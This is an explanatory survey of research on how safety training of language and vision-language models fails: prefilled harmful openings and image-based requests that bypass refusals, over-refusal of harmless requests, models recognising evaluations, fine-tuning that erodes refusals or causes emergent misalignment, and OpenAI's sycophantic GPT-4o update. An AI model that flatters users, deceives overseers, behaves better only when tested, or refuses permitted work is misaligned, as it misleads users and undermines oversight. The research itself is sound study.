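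They also compared the two versions' predictions at each token of harmful answers, using the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two models make identical predictions and grows as they differ more. The divergence was much higher over the first few tokens than later. In a third test, they gave the safety-trained model the opening of a harmful answer and let it continue. Its rate of harmful completions rose from near zero to over 50% as the opening got longer.

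Ordinary training does little to make a model refuse once its response has started harmfully. People who write demonstrations don't naturally begin a harmful answer and then refuse halfway through. Reinforcement learning scores the model on its own responses, and once these nearly always open with a refusal, it hardly ever penalises what the model would have written after a harmful opening.

Lyu, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment*, add a reason based on the training loss. Before the model chooses a token, it gives every candidate a score, or logit, and converts the scores into probabilities. For a demonstrated token with probability p, the loss −log p has a slope of p − 1 with respect to that token's logit, so training pushes the logit up in proportion to 1 − p. Suppose that, before safety training, the model gives the first word of a refusal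 a probability of 5%, and the word "request", after "I cannot fulfil your", 98% (both figures are invented). The push is 0.95 for the first word and 0.02 for "request", so nearly all the learning happens at the start of the refusal.

Real models are less extreme. In the two Llama models that Lyu and colleagues measured, the probability of the next token rose sharply after the first few positions but levelled off at around 0.5, where the push is still half its maximum. Their mechanism can therefore explain some of why later tokens change less, but probably not all of it. *Rethinking Deep Alignment Through The Lens Of Incomplete Learning* (2025) suggests that early tokens also change more because they influence every later prediction, and so receive training signal from many terms of the loss.

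As a remedy, Qi and colleagues propose training the model on responses that begin with harmful text and then refuse. They paired each of 256 harmful instructions with a harmful answer and a refusal. In half the training cases, the response was the refusal alone. In the other half, it was the first 1 to 100 tokens of the harmful answer, followed immediately by the refusal. They also trained the model on ordinary instructions paired with its own earlier answers, which preserved its other behaviour.

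| Condition | Harmful answers before | Harmful answers after |
|---|---|---|
| 5 tokens of a harmful answer supplied | 42.1% | 2.8% |
| 40 tokens supplied | 57.0% | 4.5% |
| Unusual settings for random sampling | 54.9% | 11.3% |
| Text added to the prompt by an optimisation program | 36.5% | 18.4% |

The largest gains were on the tests most like the new training data. The model also improved on optimised prompts, which the new data did not include, but only by half. Its score on a test of general helpfulness fell from 51.8% to 49.5%.

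*Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) extends the idea by training in stages, and reports suppression of unsafe text between tokens 20 and 100 that was 2.7 times as strong as with standard DPO. Lyu and colleagues argue that depth alone is not enough, because harmful text that appears late in a response, after a long refusal, can also redirect it. They propose training models to recover from harmful text at any point in a response.

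Models do seem to have the information they need to recover in this way. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) inserts the tokens that normally open an assistant's turn into a response in progress and examines the model's internal state there. As the response went on, this state distinguished harmful from harmless responses more clearly, so shallow training may fail to connect this signal to a refusal. *ShallowDefend* (October 2026) still described current safety training as shallow. Its method has the model assess the request and record a decision before it responds, so that training acts on the assessment instead of on a stock refusal phrase.

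### When the harm is in the picture

A vision-language model usually inherits its refusals from a language model that learned them on text. A projector turns each picture into vectors that the language model processes as if they were words, though they need not match the vector of any actual word. The projector learns what pictures show from captions and questions, but these don't teach it which pictures call for a refusal. The safety examples may cover a question that names a dangerous object, but not the same question asked about "this product" with a photograph of the object.

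Zou, Kang and colleagues (2025) report in *Understanding and Rectifying Safety Perception Distortion in VLMs* that this substitution raised the rate of harmful answers by 28 points for LLaVA-1.5-13B, an open model from 2023. They looked for the cause in the *activations* of two similar models, the numbers a network computes at each layer while it processes an input. They trained a simple classifier to tell from the activations whether a request was safe. It was right about 90% of the time at the middle layers on text-only requests, which had a caption in place of the picture. A classifier trained and tested on requests with pictures was right about 65% of the time.

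The errors were lopsided. When Zou and colleagues applied the text classifier to requests with pictures, it labelled about 95% of the safe ones as safe, and about 70% of the unsafe ones too. To measure this drift, they averaged the activations over sets of requests and took differences:

s = mean(safe text) − mean(unsafe text),

m = mean(unsafe requests with pictures) − mean(the same requests with captions).

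The vector s points from "unsafe" to "safe" inside the model, and m is the change that a picture causes. The more closely m aligned with s, the more often the model gave a harmful answer. Zou and colleagues then removed the part of m that lies along s while the model ran, and kept the rest, which carries the picture's content. The model's refusals recovered to about the level of its underlying language model, or better, which supports a causal role for the drift toward "safe". However, a caption puts the danger into words, so some of the difference between captions and pictures may come from the caption's greater explicitness rather than the change of medium.

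Li, Zhang and colleagues avoided captions in a larger test of ten open models. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Do VLMs Share Safety Neurons Across Modalities?*, started from 472 harmful intentions and presented each in several ways. In one version the model received the request in writing. In two others it received a neutral question, asking for the steps of the activity in the image, together with either a harmful picture or an image of the harmful words. The refusal rates of five of the models show the range:

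| Model | Written request, no picture | Harmful picture | Image of harmful words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 99.6% | 93.4% | 100.0% |
| Gemma-4-31B | 94.5% | 89.1% | 99.5% |
| InternVL3.5-8B | 92.3% | 57.8% | 89.2% |
| Qwen3.5-9B-Thinking | 98.5% | 50.8% | 93.9% |
| GLM-4.1V-9B-Thinking | 79.2% | 10.4% | 61.7% |

All ten models refused more often when the image contained harmful words than when it showed a harmful scene. When the written request was harmful, changing the image had little effect on how often most of them refused. Refusal seems to depend mainly on text, including text in images.

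Li and colleagues found a matching difference between text and pictures inside the models. Silencing about 88 neurons per model, less than 0.01% of the total, lowered refusal of harmful text by 9 to 33 points. The same search with pictures found 0 to 9 neurons, and silencing those had no consistent effect. *Risk Awareness Injection* (2026) argues that harmful pictures get past the model's safeguards when the projector places them too far from the language model's internal region for unsafe words.

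The columns for pictures and writing aren't strictly comparable because a photograph can leave room for a harmless interpretation of the activity, and a model that describes that interpretation has complied without doing harm. In tests of Google's Gemma models, *Non-Monotonic Safety Alignment Across Gemma Generations* (2026) found a large gap between compliance and harm. Counting every non-refusal as a successful attack overstated the number of harmful responses by a factor of 2 to 3, and by a factor of 6 to 16 for attacks carried over from another Gemma generation.

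Human ratings of commercial models, by contrast, show no consistent gap between prompts with images and text-only prompts. Ford, Van Doren and Dix (2026), in *Alignment Drift in Multimodal LLMs*, tested four models on 726 adversarial prompts, half of them with images. GPT-5 produced harmful content for 27.4% of the prompts with images and 26.2% of the text-only ones. The corresponding figures were 19% and 20% for Claude Sonnet 4.5, and 50% and 60% for Mistral's Pixtral Large. These models may have had better safety training on images. But some of the prompts with images paired a harmless picture with harmful text, a combination that the models in Li and colleagues' study mostly refused. The near-equal averages could therefore hide a remaining gap for harmful scenes.

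Adding vision to a model does not always make it less safe. Gemma 3 was the first Gemma generation to accept images, and 33.7% of attacks succeeded against it, a higher rate than for Gemma 2. The Gemma study suggests that the change of architecture disturbed earlier safety training. But Gemma 4 also accepts images, and it had the lowest rate in the family, 12.3%.

*OOD-MMSafe* (2026) trained three vision-language models with DPO on images and found that they improved more on openly malicious requests than on requests with unstated dangerous consequences. For example, someone might photograph a charcoal grill in a bedroom and ask how to keep it burning overnight. The wording is friendly and the picture is ordinary, so the model has to connect the two to answer safely.

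### Refusing harmless requests

A safety-trained model may also refuse requests it should answer, which is called *over-refusal*. For example, it may refuse to tell a user how to recognise signs of self-harm in a friend. Safety training can cause over-refusal when the model learns to react to a feature that often accompanies harmful requests rather than to the harm itself.

Merely attaching an image can change whether a model refuses a request. Zhang, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *The Uncontrolled Variable*, sent four models the same written requests with and without a blank white image. On 100 harmless requests that touch on sensitive subjects, the image raised Claude Sonnet 4.6's refusal rate from 12% to 63%, GPT-4o mini's from 12% to 46% and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite's from 11% to 34%. Gemini 2.5 Flash showed no significant change. The image had almost no effect on everyday requests in three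 of the four models, so it seems to lower the threshold for refusal rather than cause refusals at random.

The colour and size of the blank image affected how often the models refused. They shouldn't have mattered if the models were just treating any attachment as some evidence of risk, which would be defensible if people attach pictures to harmful requests more often than to harmless ones. Telling the models to ignore the image removed only 6 to 12 points of the increase in refusals. Zhang and colleagues also ruled out input length as the cause in one open model, Qwen3-VL-8B. It refused 54% of the borderline requests as plain text, 47% to 54% with harmless filler of the same length as an image, and 73% to 86% with the blank image.

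Attaching the blank image also reduced harmful answers, by 5 to 18 percentage points on a matched set of harmful requests. Whether that justifies the extra refusals depends on how many of the requests users send are harmful. Suppose 1,000 requests with attachments include 100 borderline harmless ones and 5 harmful ones. If the attachments had the largest effects measured on both kinds of request, they would cause 51 extra refusals of harmless requests and prevent about one harmful answer. The trade-off was even worse for one open model, which answered only 2% of harmful requests without the image but refused 29 percentage points more of the harmless ones with it.

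A model may give few harmful answers partly because it also refuses harmless requests, so testing for both errors requires matched harmful and harmless inputs. *DUAL-Bench* (2025) always asks the model to describe a picture containing a written instruction, which is harmful in some pictures and harmless in others. A model that refuses both kinds has learned to avoid pictures with written instructions, whether or not the instructions are harmful.

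### Tests that differ from use

The conditions of a test can change the behaviour it is meant to measure. In a test with no image in the input, Zhang and colleagues added one line to Gemini 2.5 Flash's instructions, asking it to respond to the text of the request, and its refusal rate on harmless requests rose by 10 points. A testing program that adds such a line measures a slightly different system from the one people use. The choice of requests can also affect the results. The first 100 borderline requests in the benchmark they used came from only two of its ten categories, so Zhang and colleagues repeated the test with 30 requests from each category.

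A harder problem arises when a model has *evaluation awareness*, the ability to distinguish evaluations from ordinary use. Researchers often measure this by how often a model's chain of thought (the reasoning it writes before its answer) mentions being tested. In September 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behaviour, reported that evaluation awareness rose from 2% to 20.6% during one experimental OpenAI training run.

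That figure alone doesn't show that the model behaved better when it noticed a test. If it did, the measured failure rate would be too low. Let q be the failure rate in ordinary use and a the share of tests that the model recognises, and suppose it never fails in a test that it recognises. The measured rate is then

q · (1 − a).

If q is 10% and a is 20.6%, the test would show 7.9%, a modest error. If a rose to 90%, the test would show 1%, although nothing would have changed for users. Developers could mistake that fall for an improvement in safety. Counting mentions of testing in the chain of thought gives only a lower limit on a, because a model can respond to signs of a test without writing about them.

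### How far a safety claim reaches

Qi and colleagues found that safety-trained Llama-2-7B gave no harmful answers to 330 plain requests. If those requests were a random sample of a larger population, the failure rate in that population would be below about 0.9% with 95% confidence (roughly 3 divided by the number of tests). But when the response already began with 40 tokens of a harmful answer, the model's failure rate on requests from the same benchmark was 57.0%. Testing more plain requests would have lowered the uncertainty about plain requests without measuring how the model behaves when a harmful answer has already been started.

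A measured refusal rate applies only to inputs like those tested, in the same language, medium and interface, and with responses that begin the same way. Testing written requests doesn't establish that a model will refuse the same requests in pictures, or that a low rate of over-refusal on plain text will hold for messages with attachments. A claim that a model resists jailbreaks covers only the attacks tested. A claim about behaviour in ordinary use also needs evidence that the model can't distinguish tests from ordinary use, or that it behaves the same way when it can. All of these claims apply only to the tested weights, since later training can weaken refusal.

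To support broader claims, developers need a different kind of test, in which they leave some kinds of input out of safety training and then check the model on them. The recovery training of Qi and colleagues only partly passed such a test. Harmful answers to optimised prompts fell by half even though the new training data contained no such prompts, but 18.4% of the prompts still produced harmful answers.

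## What else changes when a model is fine-tuned for a new task?

Fine-tuning can change a model's behaviour on inputs that have nothing to do with the new task, because the same weights produce all of its behaviour. Each step of fine-tuning computes the gradient g, a list of the rates at which the loss on the new examples changes with each weight. It then moves the weights a short way in the opposite direction:

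θ′ = θ − η g,

where η is the step size. Now take an input z outside the new data, such as a harmful request that the model has learned to refuse, and let g_z be the gradient of the loss on the right response to it. To a first approximation, the step changes that loss by

−η (g_z · g),

where g_z · g is the sum of the products of matching entries. In a model with only two weights, g = (3, 1) and g_z = (−2, 1) would give a sum of −5, so a step of size 0.01 would raise the loss on z by 0.05 and make the refusal slightly less likely. The step leaves z alone only if the sum is zero. That rarely happens exactly when both inputs pass through the same layers and use many of the same features, the properties of an input that a network computes on the way to its answer.

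Ordinary fine-tuning does not correct a model that stops refusing harmful requests. The loss measures errors only on the new examples, so if none of them contains a harmful request, the loss is the same whether or not the model still refuses such requests. A developer can therefore see the loss fall and accuracy on the new task rise while the model stops refusing.

### Accuracy lost on unfamiliar inputs

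*Fine-Tuning can Distort Pretrained Features and Underperform Out-of-Distribution* (Kumar, Raghunathan and colleagues, 2022), the classic account of lost robustness, compared two ways to adapt a pretrained model for image classification. Full fine-tuning changes every weight. *Linear probing* keeps the pretrained features fixed and trains only the last layer, or head, which turns features into an answer. Across ten distribution shifts, full fine-tuning was more accurate than linear probing on inputs like the new training data (85% against 83%) but less accurate on unfamiliar ones (59% against 66%).

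Their explanation is *feature distortion*. Fine-tuning changes the features of inputs that resemble the new data and leaves other features nearly as they were, so a head fitted to the changed features works badly with the rest. A small example, simpler than theirs, shows how. Suppose the right answer to a pair of numbers is x₁ + x₂, and the model predicts

v · (b₁x₁ + b₂x₂),

where b₁ and b₂ are pretrained and v is the head. Pretraining has left b₁ = b₂ = 1, so v = 1 would be right for every input. The new training data contain only inputs with x₂ = 0, and the head starts at v = 0. Linear probing holds b₁ and b₂ fixed and finds v = 1. Full fine-tuning in very small steps raises v and b₁ together until their product is 1, at about v = 0.79 and b₁ = 1.27. It never touches b₂, because x₂ is zero in every example. The model is now perfect on its training data, but for x₁ = 0 and x₂ = 1 it answers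 0.79 instead of 1.

Kumar and colleagues proved for simple linear networks that stopping training early doesn't avoid the problem. They propose training the head first and then fine-tuning everything. In the example, v would already be 1 when full fine-tuning began, so no error would be left to push b₁ away from b₂. On the real datasets, this method was 1 point more accurate than full fine-tuning on familiar inputs and 10 points more accurate on unfamiliar ones. Full fine-tuning alone could still beat linear probing on unfamiliar inputs when the pretrained features were poor or the shift was small.

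A badly chosen starting head can't be the whole explanation, because CLIP loses robustness even when fine-tuning starts from a usable head, which its text encoder supplies from the class names. In *Robust fine-tuning of zero-shot models*, Wortsman, Ilharco and colleagues (2021) fine-tuned a large CLIP model on ImageNet from that head. Accuracy rose on ImageNet and ImageNetV2 but fell by 12 points on the difficult photographs of ImageNet-A.

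| CLIP model | ImageNet | ImageNetV2 | ImageNet-A | Average of five shifts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 76.6% | 70.5% | 77.7% | 73.4% |
| After fine-tuning | 86.2% | 76.8% | 65.4% | 68.6% |
| Average of the two sets of weights | 86.8% | 79.5% | 79.9% | 76.9% |

The last row shows their remedy, *weight averaging*:

averaged weights = (1 − α) · old weights + α · new weights.

If fine-tuning moved one weight from 0.20 to 0.60, then α = 0.5 gives 0.40, and every other weight is averaged the same way. Averaging the two models' *accuracies* would give 81.4% on ImageNet and 71.0% under shift. The model with averaged weights did better than those figures and better than either original model. This is surprising because averaging the weights of two networks trained from different random starts gives a network that does no better than guessing. A fine-tuned model's weights seem to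 stay close enough to the original's that weights between the two also work well.

Wortsman and colleagues also found that models trained with two different settings could differ in accuracy by 0.3 points on ImageNet but by as much as 8 points under distribution shift. A team that chooses its settings by accuracy on the new task may therefore pick a much less robust model without noticing.

Both studies are now history, and they tested classifiers rather than models that write answers. Later methods keep the idea of averaging but train fewer weights. *Efficient and Versatile Robust Fine-Tuning of Zero-shot Models* (2024) builds the averaging into small added modules, which hold 13% as many parameters as CLIP's encoders, and extends the tests to image search and to marking out objects in pictures. For language models, researchers now often use *low-rank adaptation* (LoRA), which freezes an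 original weight matrix W and trains a correction made of two thin matrices:

W′ = W + BA.

If W has 1,000 rows and 1,000 columns, B might have 8 columns and A 8 rows, so training sets 16,000 numbers instead of a million. The 8 is called the rank. Removing the correction BA restores the original model exactly, which makes a bad update easy to reverse. While BA is in place, however, it can affect any behaviour that depends on W.

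### Refusals lost to harmless training data

Fine-tuning can weaken refusals even when the new data contain nothing harmful. In *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned two safety-trained models on three ordinary datasets. Alpaca and Dolly contain everyday instructions with answers, and LLaVA-Instruct contains conversations about pictures. They gave each model 330 harmful instructions before and after fine-tuning, and GPT-4 scored the responses from 1 to 5. The table shows the share of responses with the worst score.

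| Model and new data | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo, Alpaca | 5.5% | 31.8% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo, Dolly | 4.5% | 23.9% |
| Llama-2-7B-Chat, Alpaca | 0.3% | 16.1% |
| Llama-2-7B-Chat, Dolly | 0.6% | 12.1% |
| Llama-2-7B-Chat, LLaVA-Instruct | 0.0% | 18.8% |

For the last row, Qi and colleagues joined the language model to CLIP's image encoder to make a vision-language model. Building such a model can therefore weaken its refusals before any customer adapts it. By the time anyone gives it harmful pictures, its refusals are already weaker than those of the original language model.

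Fine-tuning on Alpaca generally did more damage with a higher learning rate and smaller batches, but more passes over the data did not always add to the damage. Requests about malware, fraud, economic harm and political campaigning were consistently among the worst affected, so an average over all subjects can hide a large loss in one of them.

Shallow safety alignment probably contributes, because every Alpaca example trains the model to start answering in the first few tokens of its response instead of refusing.

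Newer models have the same weakness. *RefusalGuard* (2026) reports that Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B became substantially less safe after LoRA fine-tuning on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, though the loss was smaller than after training on harmful data. Arithmetic has almost nothing in common with harmful requests, so fine-tuning data can change how a model treats those requests without resembling them.

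A fine-tuned model may still recognise harmful requests after it stops refusing them. *Benign Fine-Tuning Breaks Safety Alignment in Audio LLMs* (2026) found that harmless fine-tuning suppressed refusal in models that take speech and other sound as input, but left their internal detection of harm intact. *When Safety Routing Breaks* (2026) argues that harmless fine-tuning disrupts a mechanism on the output side of the network that routes requests to a refusal. This would explain why refusals are easy to lose and why they can come back, since the model would not need to relearn what a harmful request looks like.

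### Broad misbehaviour after narrow training

A fine-tuned model can also start giving harmful answers to harmless questions. In 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 programming requests paired with code that had hidden security flaws. The model then sometimes praised dictators or recommended crimes when asked about things unrelated to programming, an effect they named *emergent misalignment*. Nadaf (2026) recounts in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* that the rate was 20% on eight questions that Betley's team had selected, but 6% on 48 questions they had fixed in advance.

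The most informative control used the same flawed code but presented it as material for a course on computer security. A model trained on this version showed little of the broad misbehaviour, so the flawed code alone was not enough to cause it. The intention implied by the examples also seemed to matter.

Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI found the effect well beyond code in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025). They generated 6,000 questions in each of eight subjects, including health, law, personal finance and car maintenance, and fine-tuned GPT-4o separately on correct, obviously wrong and subtly wrong answers. Only the wrong answers caused broad misalignment. A model trained on bad car advice suggested robbing a bank when asked for quick ways to make money. Subtly wrong answers caused slightly more misalignment than obviously wrong ones, and a person checking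 the data is less likely to catch them.

Emergent misalignment is a different failure from lost refusals. Wang and colleagues found about as much of it after fine-tuning a version of GPT-4o without safety training, which had few refusals to lose, as in the safety-trained version. In *An Emergent Mirage*, Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) reproduced the effect in an open model, Qwen2.5-14B, but found no strong sign of it on a standard test of harmful requests. A developer who re-tests only refusals could therefore release a model that gives dangerous advice in response to harmless requests.

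The leading explanation is that a model learns to imitate many kinds of character in pre-training, and that bad examples strengthen the kind of character who would write them. To look for evidence of this, Wang and colleagues used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that splits a model's activations into many features, only a few of which are active at a time. They searched 2.1 million features for those whose activity rose most after training on wrong answers. The most influential one, which they called the "toxic persona" feature, was usually active on the speech of morally dubious characters in the pre-training text. Adding it to the activations of the original GPT-4o produced misaligned answers, and subtracting it from those of the misaligned models suppressed such answers.

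Later work supports this account but complicates it. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (Vetter, Kaczér et al., 2026) found similar features in four open models and traced them to web documents about villains and domination. Fine-tuning on those documents did not reliably cause emergent misalignment, but fine-tuning on question-and-answer pairs generated from the same content did. Examples of an *assistant* behaving badly seem to matter more than stories about bad people. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff et al., 2026) used the model's activations before fine-tuning to predict how misaligned its answers to particular questions would be afterwards, which also suggests that the training draws on something already in the model.

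Nadaf found a small set of directions in Qwen2.5-14B's activations that differed between a reckless speaker and a careful one, and found much the same set in four unrelated subjects. Blocking these directions throughout fine-tuning cut broad misalignment from 27.7% of answers to none, whereas blocking random directions had no effect. The control with educational code gave mixed results. The first training step on the insecure code pushed the model toward misaligned answers about 7% more strongly than the same code with an educational framing. But the trained models gave misaligned answers 1.8% to 5.2% of the time after insecure code and 4.5% to 8.0% of the time after educational code, which is if anything the reverse of the original finding. These results come from one researcher and one model, but they leave the role of implied intention less certain than the GPT-4o result suggested.

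It is also unclear how often this happens outside experiments, because most of the training sets came from models instructed to give bad answers. When Wang and colleagues used data written by people, they saw broad misalignment only in models that had become slightly incoherent or were slightly misaligned to begin with. Models that learned to cheat on real coding tasks did not become broadly misaligned, but they deceived and undermined oversight more often.

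Gulati and Raval (2026), in *Narrow Fine-Tuning Erodes Safety Alignment in Vision-Language Agents*, repeated the experiment with pictures. They fine-tuned Gemma3-4B on 1,500 examples from a set of face photographs paired with racist answers, then tested it on everyday questions. A second model scored each answer's misalignment from 0 to 100, and they kept the worst of three answers to each question. The average rose from 1.4 to 70.7 on questions about ordinary pictures and reached 41.2 on text-only questions. With a very small adapter (rank 8), the average was 39.1 on picture questions but only 1.2 on text-only questions, so a text-only test would have detected almost no misalignment.

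The two tests used different questions, and the picture test was closer to the training data because all the training examples contained pictures, so the gap doesn't show that pictures are inherently more dangerous. Gulati and Raval also report a score of 39.12 ± 1.51 for a training set with only 10% harmful examples. They give exactly the same result for the rank-8 adapter trained on only harmful data, so one of the two figures may be a mistake.

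### An update that OpenAI withdrew

In April 2025, OpenAI released an ordinary update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT that had a serious side effect. The new version was markedly more *sycophantic*, meaning that it told users what they wanted to hear. It flattered them and endorsed their doubts, anger and impulsive plans. OpenAI completed the release on 25 April and began to restore the previous version on 28 April.

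In its account the following month, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, OpenAI wrote that the update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial. One was an extra reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of answers. OpenAI believed that the changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

An example with invented numbers shows how this can happen. Suppose the main signal scores a frank answer 2 and a flattering one 1, while user ratings score them 0 and 3. With the main signal alone, training favours the frank answer. Adding half the user rating makes the totals 2 and 2.5, so training favours flattery, although nobody decided that it should. The new signal rewards the unwanted behaviour, whereas training a model on mathematics merely leaves refusals out of the objective.

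OpenAI's automated evaluations before release looked good, and the small group of users who tried the new version seemed to like it. Some expert testers said its behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy and released it based on the other results. User approval was a particularly poor check because the update had trained the model to earn it.

Afterwards, OpenAI said it would add sycophancy to its release tests and let behavioural problems block a launch even when the measured results were good. It also planned to give more weight to hands-on testing and to let volunteers try some versions early. These measures affect how OpenAI decides whether to release a model more than they affect the training that caused the problem. They would catch a different side effect only if a tester noticed it or someone had written a test for it.

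### What the remedies cost

Developers can mix safety examples into the new data, limit how far the weights move, or test the model again. (When they only need to correct one fact, they may edit the model instead, though edits have side effects of their own.)

Safety examples are easy to add to the training data, but they restore only part of the safety that fine-tuning removes. In 2023 experiments by Qi and colleagues, GPT-3.5 Turbo gave the worst-scoring answers to 31.8% of harmful instructions after training on Alpaca. Mixing in 250, 500 or 1,000 safety examples lowered the rate to 21.8%, 19.7% and 22.1%, respectively. Quadrupling the number of examples made no real difference, and all three rates remained far above the 5.5% measured before fine-tuning.

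The main side effect of stronger safety training is over-refusal, where a model also refuses harmless requests. *Visual Grounding Safety in Vision-Language Models* (2026) describes fine-tuning a model to refuse harmful requests to point out things in a picture. Refusals rose from 9.7% to 96.5% on one set of such requests, and from 15.3% to 24.7% on a separate test of harmless requests. The paper also cites a much larger increase from an earlier result, in which fine-tuning another model on VLGuard, a safety dataset for vision-language models, raised refusals on the same harmless test from 21% to 95%, which would make the model useless for many purposes.

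Repairing a misaligned model can look easier than it is. Wang and colleagues cut the misalignment of their insecure-code model to 0.1% with only 120 examples of secure code, and to 0.5% with the same amount of correct health advice. Rao and colleagues at first saw an equally fast recovery in Qwen2.5-14B after 40 examples of good financial advice, but the good answers were much longer than the bad ones. When they matched the lengths, the rapid recovery largely disappeared, and a repaired model could become misaligned again. In the vision-language experiment, about 2,000 harmless examples from another subject reduced the score only from 70.7 to 40.8.

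A repair may also hide the problem without removing it. *Knowingly Wrong* (2026) cites work by Dubiński and colleagues in which diluting the bad data, or fine-tuning on harmless data afterwards, made emergent misalignment disappear from general tests. The models still misbehaved when a prompt resembled the original training examples.

Limiting how the weights can change works well if it limits the right changes. Weight averaging needs no extra training and did not reduce accuracy in the ImageNet experiments. But it requires an original model that can already do the task to some extent, and those experiments didn't measure refusals. A small adapter limits the change only loosely, as the rank-8 result with pictures shows. Nadaf's method of blocking certain directions prevented all broad misalignment but also stopped the model from learning the narrow behaviour in the training data. That is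 no loss when the behaviour is bad advice, but it would be unacceptable to a company whose product depended on what the model learned. *RefusalGuard* protects the internal structure that supports refusal, and reports much better safety than plain LoRA with competitive accuracy in mathematics. However, the method requires finding that structure first and doesn't protect behaviours outside it.

Re-testing doesn't change the model, so it can't make it worse, but developers must pay for it with every new version. A useful set of tests would include harmful requests, harmless ones, unrelated everyday questions, and pictures if the model accepts them. The findings of Dubiński and colleagues are a reason to add prompts that look like the fine-tuning data. Developers also need to run the same tests on the old version, because a misalignment rate of 2% after fine-tuning isn't an increase if the rate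 was already 2%.

### Explaining the difference between two versions

A test can show that a model's behaviour has changed without showing what changed inside the model. Ciaperoni, Pappalardo and colleagues (2026) argue in *Comparing Explanations is Not Enough, Explain the Change* that explanations should address the change itself. An explanation of the new model alone can't separate what the update introduced from what was already there.

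They begin with a measured behaviour B and say that it has shifted when

|B(new model) − B(old model)| > ε,

where ε is a threshold chosen for the use. In their illustration, three successive versions of a medical assistant correctly tell users to seek urgent care 85%, 90% and 20% of the time. With a threshold of 10 points, only the last change needs an explanation.

They then set ten requirements for that explanation. Both versions of the model must be tested on the same prompts, and the explanation must locate the change in an identifiable part of the model and connect it to the behaviour that shifted. It must hold up when people rephrase the prompts or repeat the training, and it must be specific to this update. An intervention must confirm the suspected cause, and the result should suggest a practical fix. The report should also identify when the change began, record the data and settings,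 and make clear which conclusions are correlations and which are tested causes.

Testing for specificity requires a *placebo model*, a copy trained by the same procedure on harmless data. Ciaperoni and colleagues fine-tuned one copy of a very small model, Qwen2.5 with 0.5 billion parameters, on bad medical advice and another, the placebo, on correct advice. The original model recommended urgent care for 29.0% of 93 urgent cases. Training on bad advice lowered this rate by 8.6 to 29.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval). For the placebo, the interval ran from a fall of 4.3 points to a rise of 18.3, so the change was not statistically significant, but the test was too small to rule out a considerable one.

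Comparing the versions revealed things that examining the new model alone did not. For example, a standard attribution method, which estimates how much each word of the prompt contributed to the answer, singled out "headache" in the new model. The comparison showed that the contribution of "mild" had grown most, which is consistent with the model having learned to play symptoms down. Of the 20 sparse autoencoder features that changed most, eight had become less active, and none of those eight was among the new model's 20 most active features, so someone looking only at the new model would have had no reason to notice them.

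The old and new models differed mainly in their last three layers. Replacing the new model's activations at the third-to-last layer with the old model's raised the rate of urgent-care advice by 11.8 points. The same replacement at an early layer did not significantly restore the advice. This is good evidence that the later layer accounts for part of the change, though the old behaviour did not fully return.

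Testing is enough for some decisions. OpenAI, for example, could withdraw its sycophantic update without knowing which features had changed. But Ciaperoni and colleagues argue that tests alone can't anticipate the next shift or guide a targeted repair. The strongest support comes from the earlier OpenAI study, where the toxic persona feature became more active when only 5% of the training data was wrong, while the misalignment tests still gave a score of zero. Wang and colleagues also looked only at activations on the training data, without any test questions, and found that feature and three related ones among the 100 that had risen most. This approach could conceivably find a problem nobody has written a test for. But they already knew what kind of problem they were looking for, the fine-tuning was brief, and the misbehaviour was blatant.

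Such comparisons depend on access that most users of a model don't have. Replacing activations requires access to the internals of both versions, tracing a change to particular examples requires the training data, and finding when it began requires copies saved during training. A placebo requires another training run, which is trivial for a model with half a billion parameters but expensive for a large one. A company that uses a model only through a provider's interface can still send the same prompts to two versions and compare the answers, if the old version remains available.

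## Can one fact be corrected without changing the rest of the model?

Fine-tuning can change behaviour unrelated to the new data, so a developer who only needs to correct one outdated answer has reason to avoid it. *Model editing* is the attempt to change one fact or behaviour of a trained model without retraining it. *BalancEdit* (Guo, Hu and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with an invented fact, that HP computers are now called Lenovo. The edit consists of a photograph of an HP computer, the question "What brand is this computer?" and the new answer, "lenovo".

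Let x₀ be that photograph with its question, y′ the new answer, f the original model and f′ the edited one. A good edit meets three conditions:

- *Reliability*: f′(x₀) = y′.
- *Generality*: f′(x) = y′ for every related input x, such as another photograph of an HP computer or the same question in other words.
- *Locality*: f′(x) = f(x) for every unrelated input x, such as a photograph of a Dell.

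Locality measures how closely the edited model's outputs match the original's on inputs unrelated to the edit, whether or not the original was correct. If the original model mistook a Dell for an Acer, a perfectly local edit of an unrelated fact preserves that mistake.

Guo and colleagues compared the answers of several editing methods to the HP question:

| Picture | No edit | IKE | MEND | GRACE | BalancEdit |
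|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Edited photograph | hp | lenovo | lenovo | lenovo | lenovo |
| Another HP | hp | lenovo | lenovo | hp | lenovo |
| A Dell | dell | lenovo | lenovo | dell | dell |
| Black image | black | lenovo | lenovo | black | black |

IKE retrieves similar facts and adds them to the prompt, without changing the weights. MEND uses a second network, trained beforehand, to predict a change to the weights. After either edit, the model answers "lenovo" even to a black image, so the new answer is tied to the question regardless of the picture. GRACE applies its edits too narrowly. It stores an internal vector for each edit along with a replacement vector, and uses the replacement only when a later input is very close to the stored vector, which excludes even another HP computer.

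Widening an edit to cover more related inputs tends to affect unrelated ones too, which is called the *generality-locality trade-off*. How far an edit should reach also depends on the fact. A new name for one cat should apply only to pictures of that cat, while a new name for a breed should apply to pictures of every cat of that breed.

### How BalancEdit sets an edit's reach

BalancEdit keeps the original weights and attaches a list of edits, the *codebook*, to one layer of the language model. It adds an entry as follows:

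1. **Key.** It runs the photograph and question through the layers before the chosen one and averages the resulting vectors into a single vector, k.
2. **Retrained layer.** It fine-tunes a copy of the chosen layer until the model gives the new answer.
3. **Positive sample.** It keeps the photograph but has the model rephrase the question, then measures the distance d⁺ from this input's vector to k.
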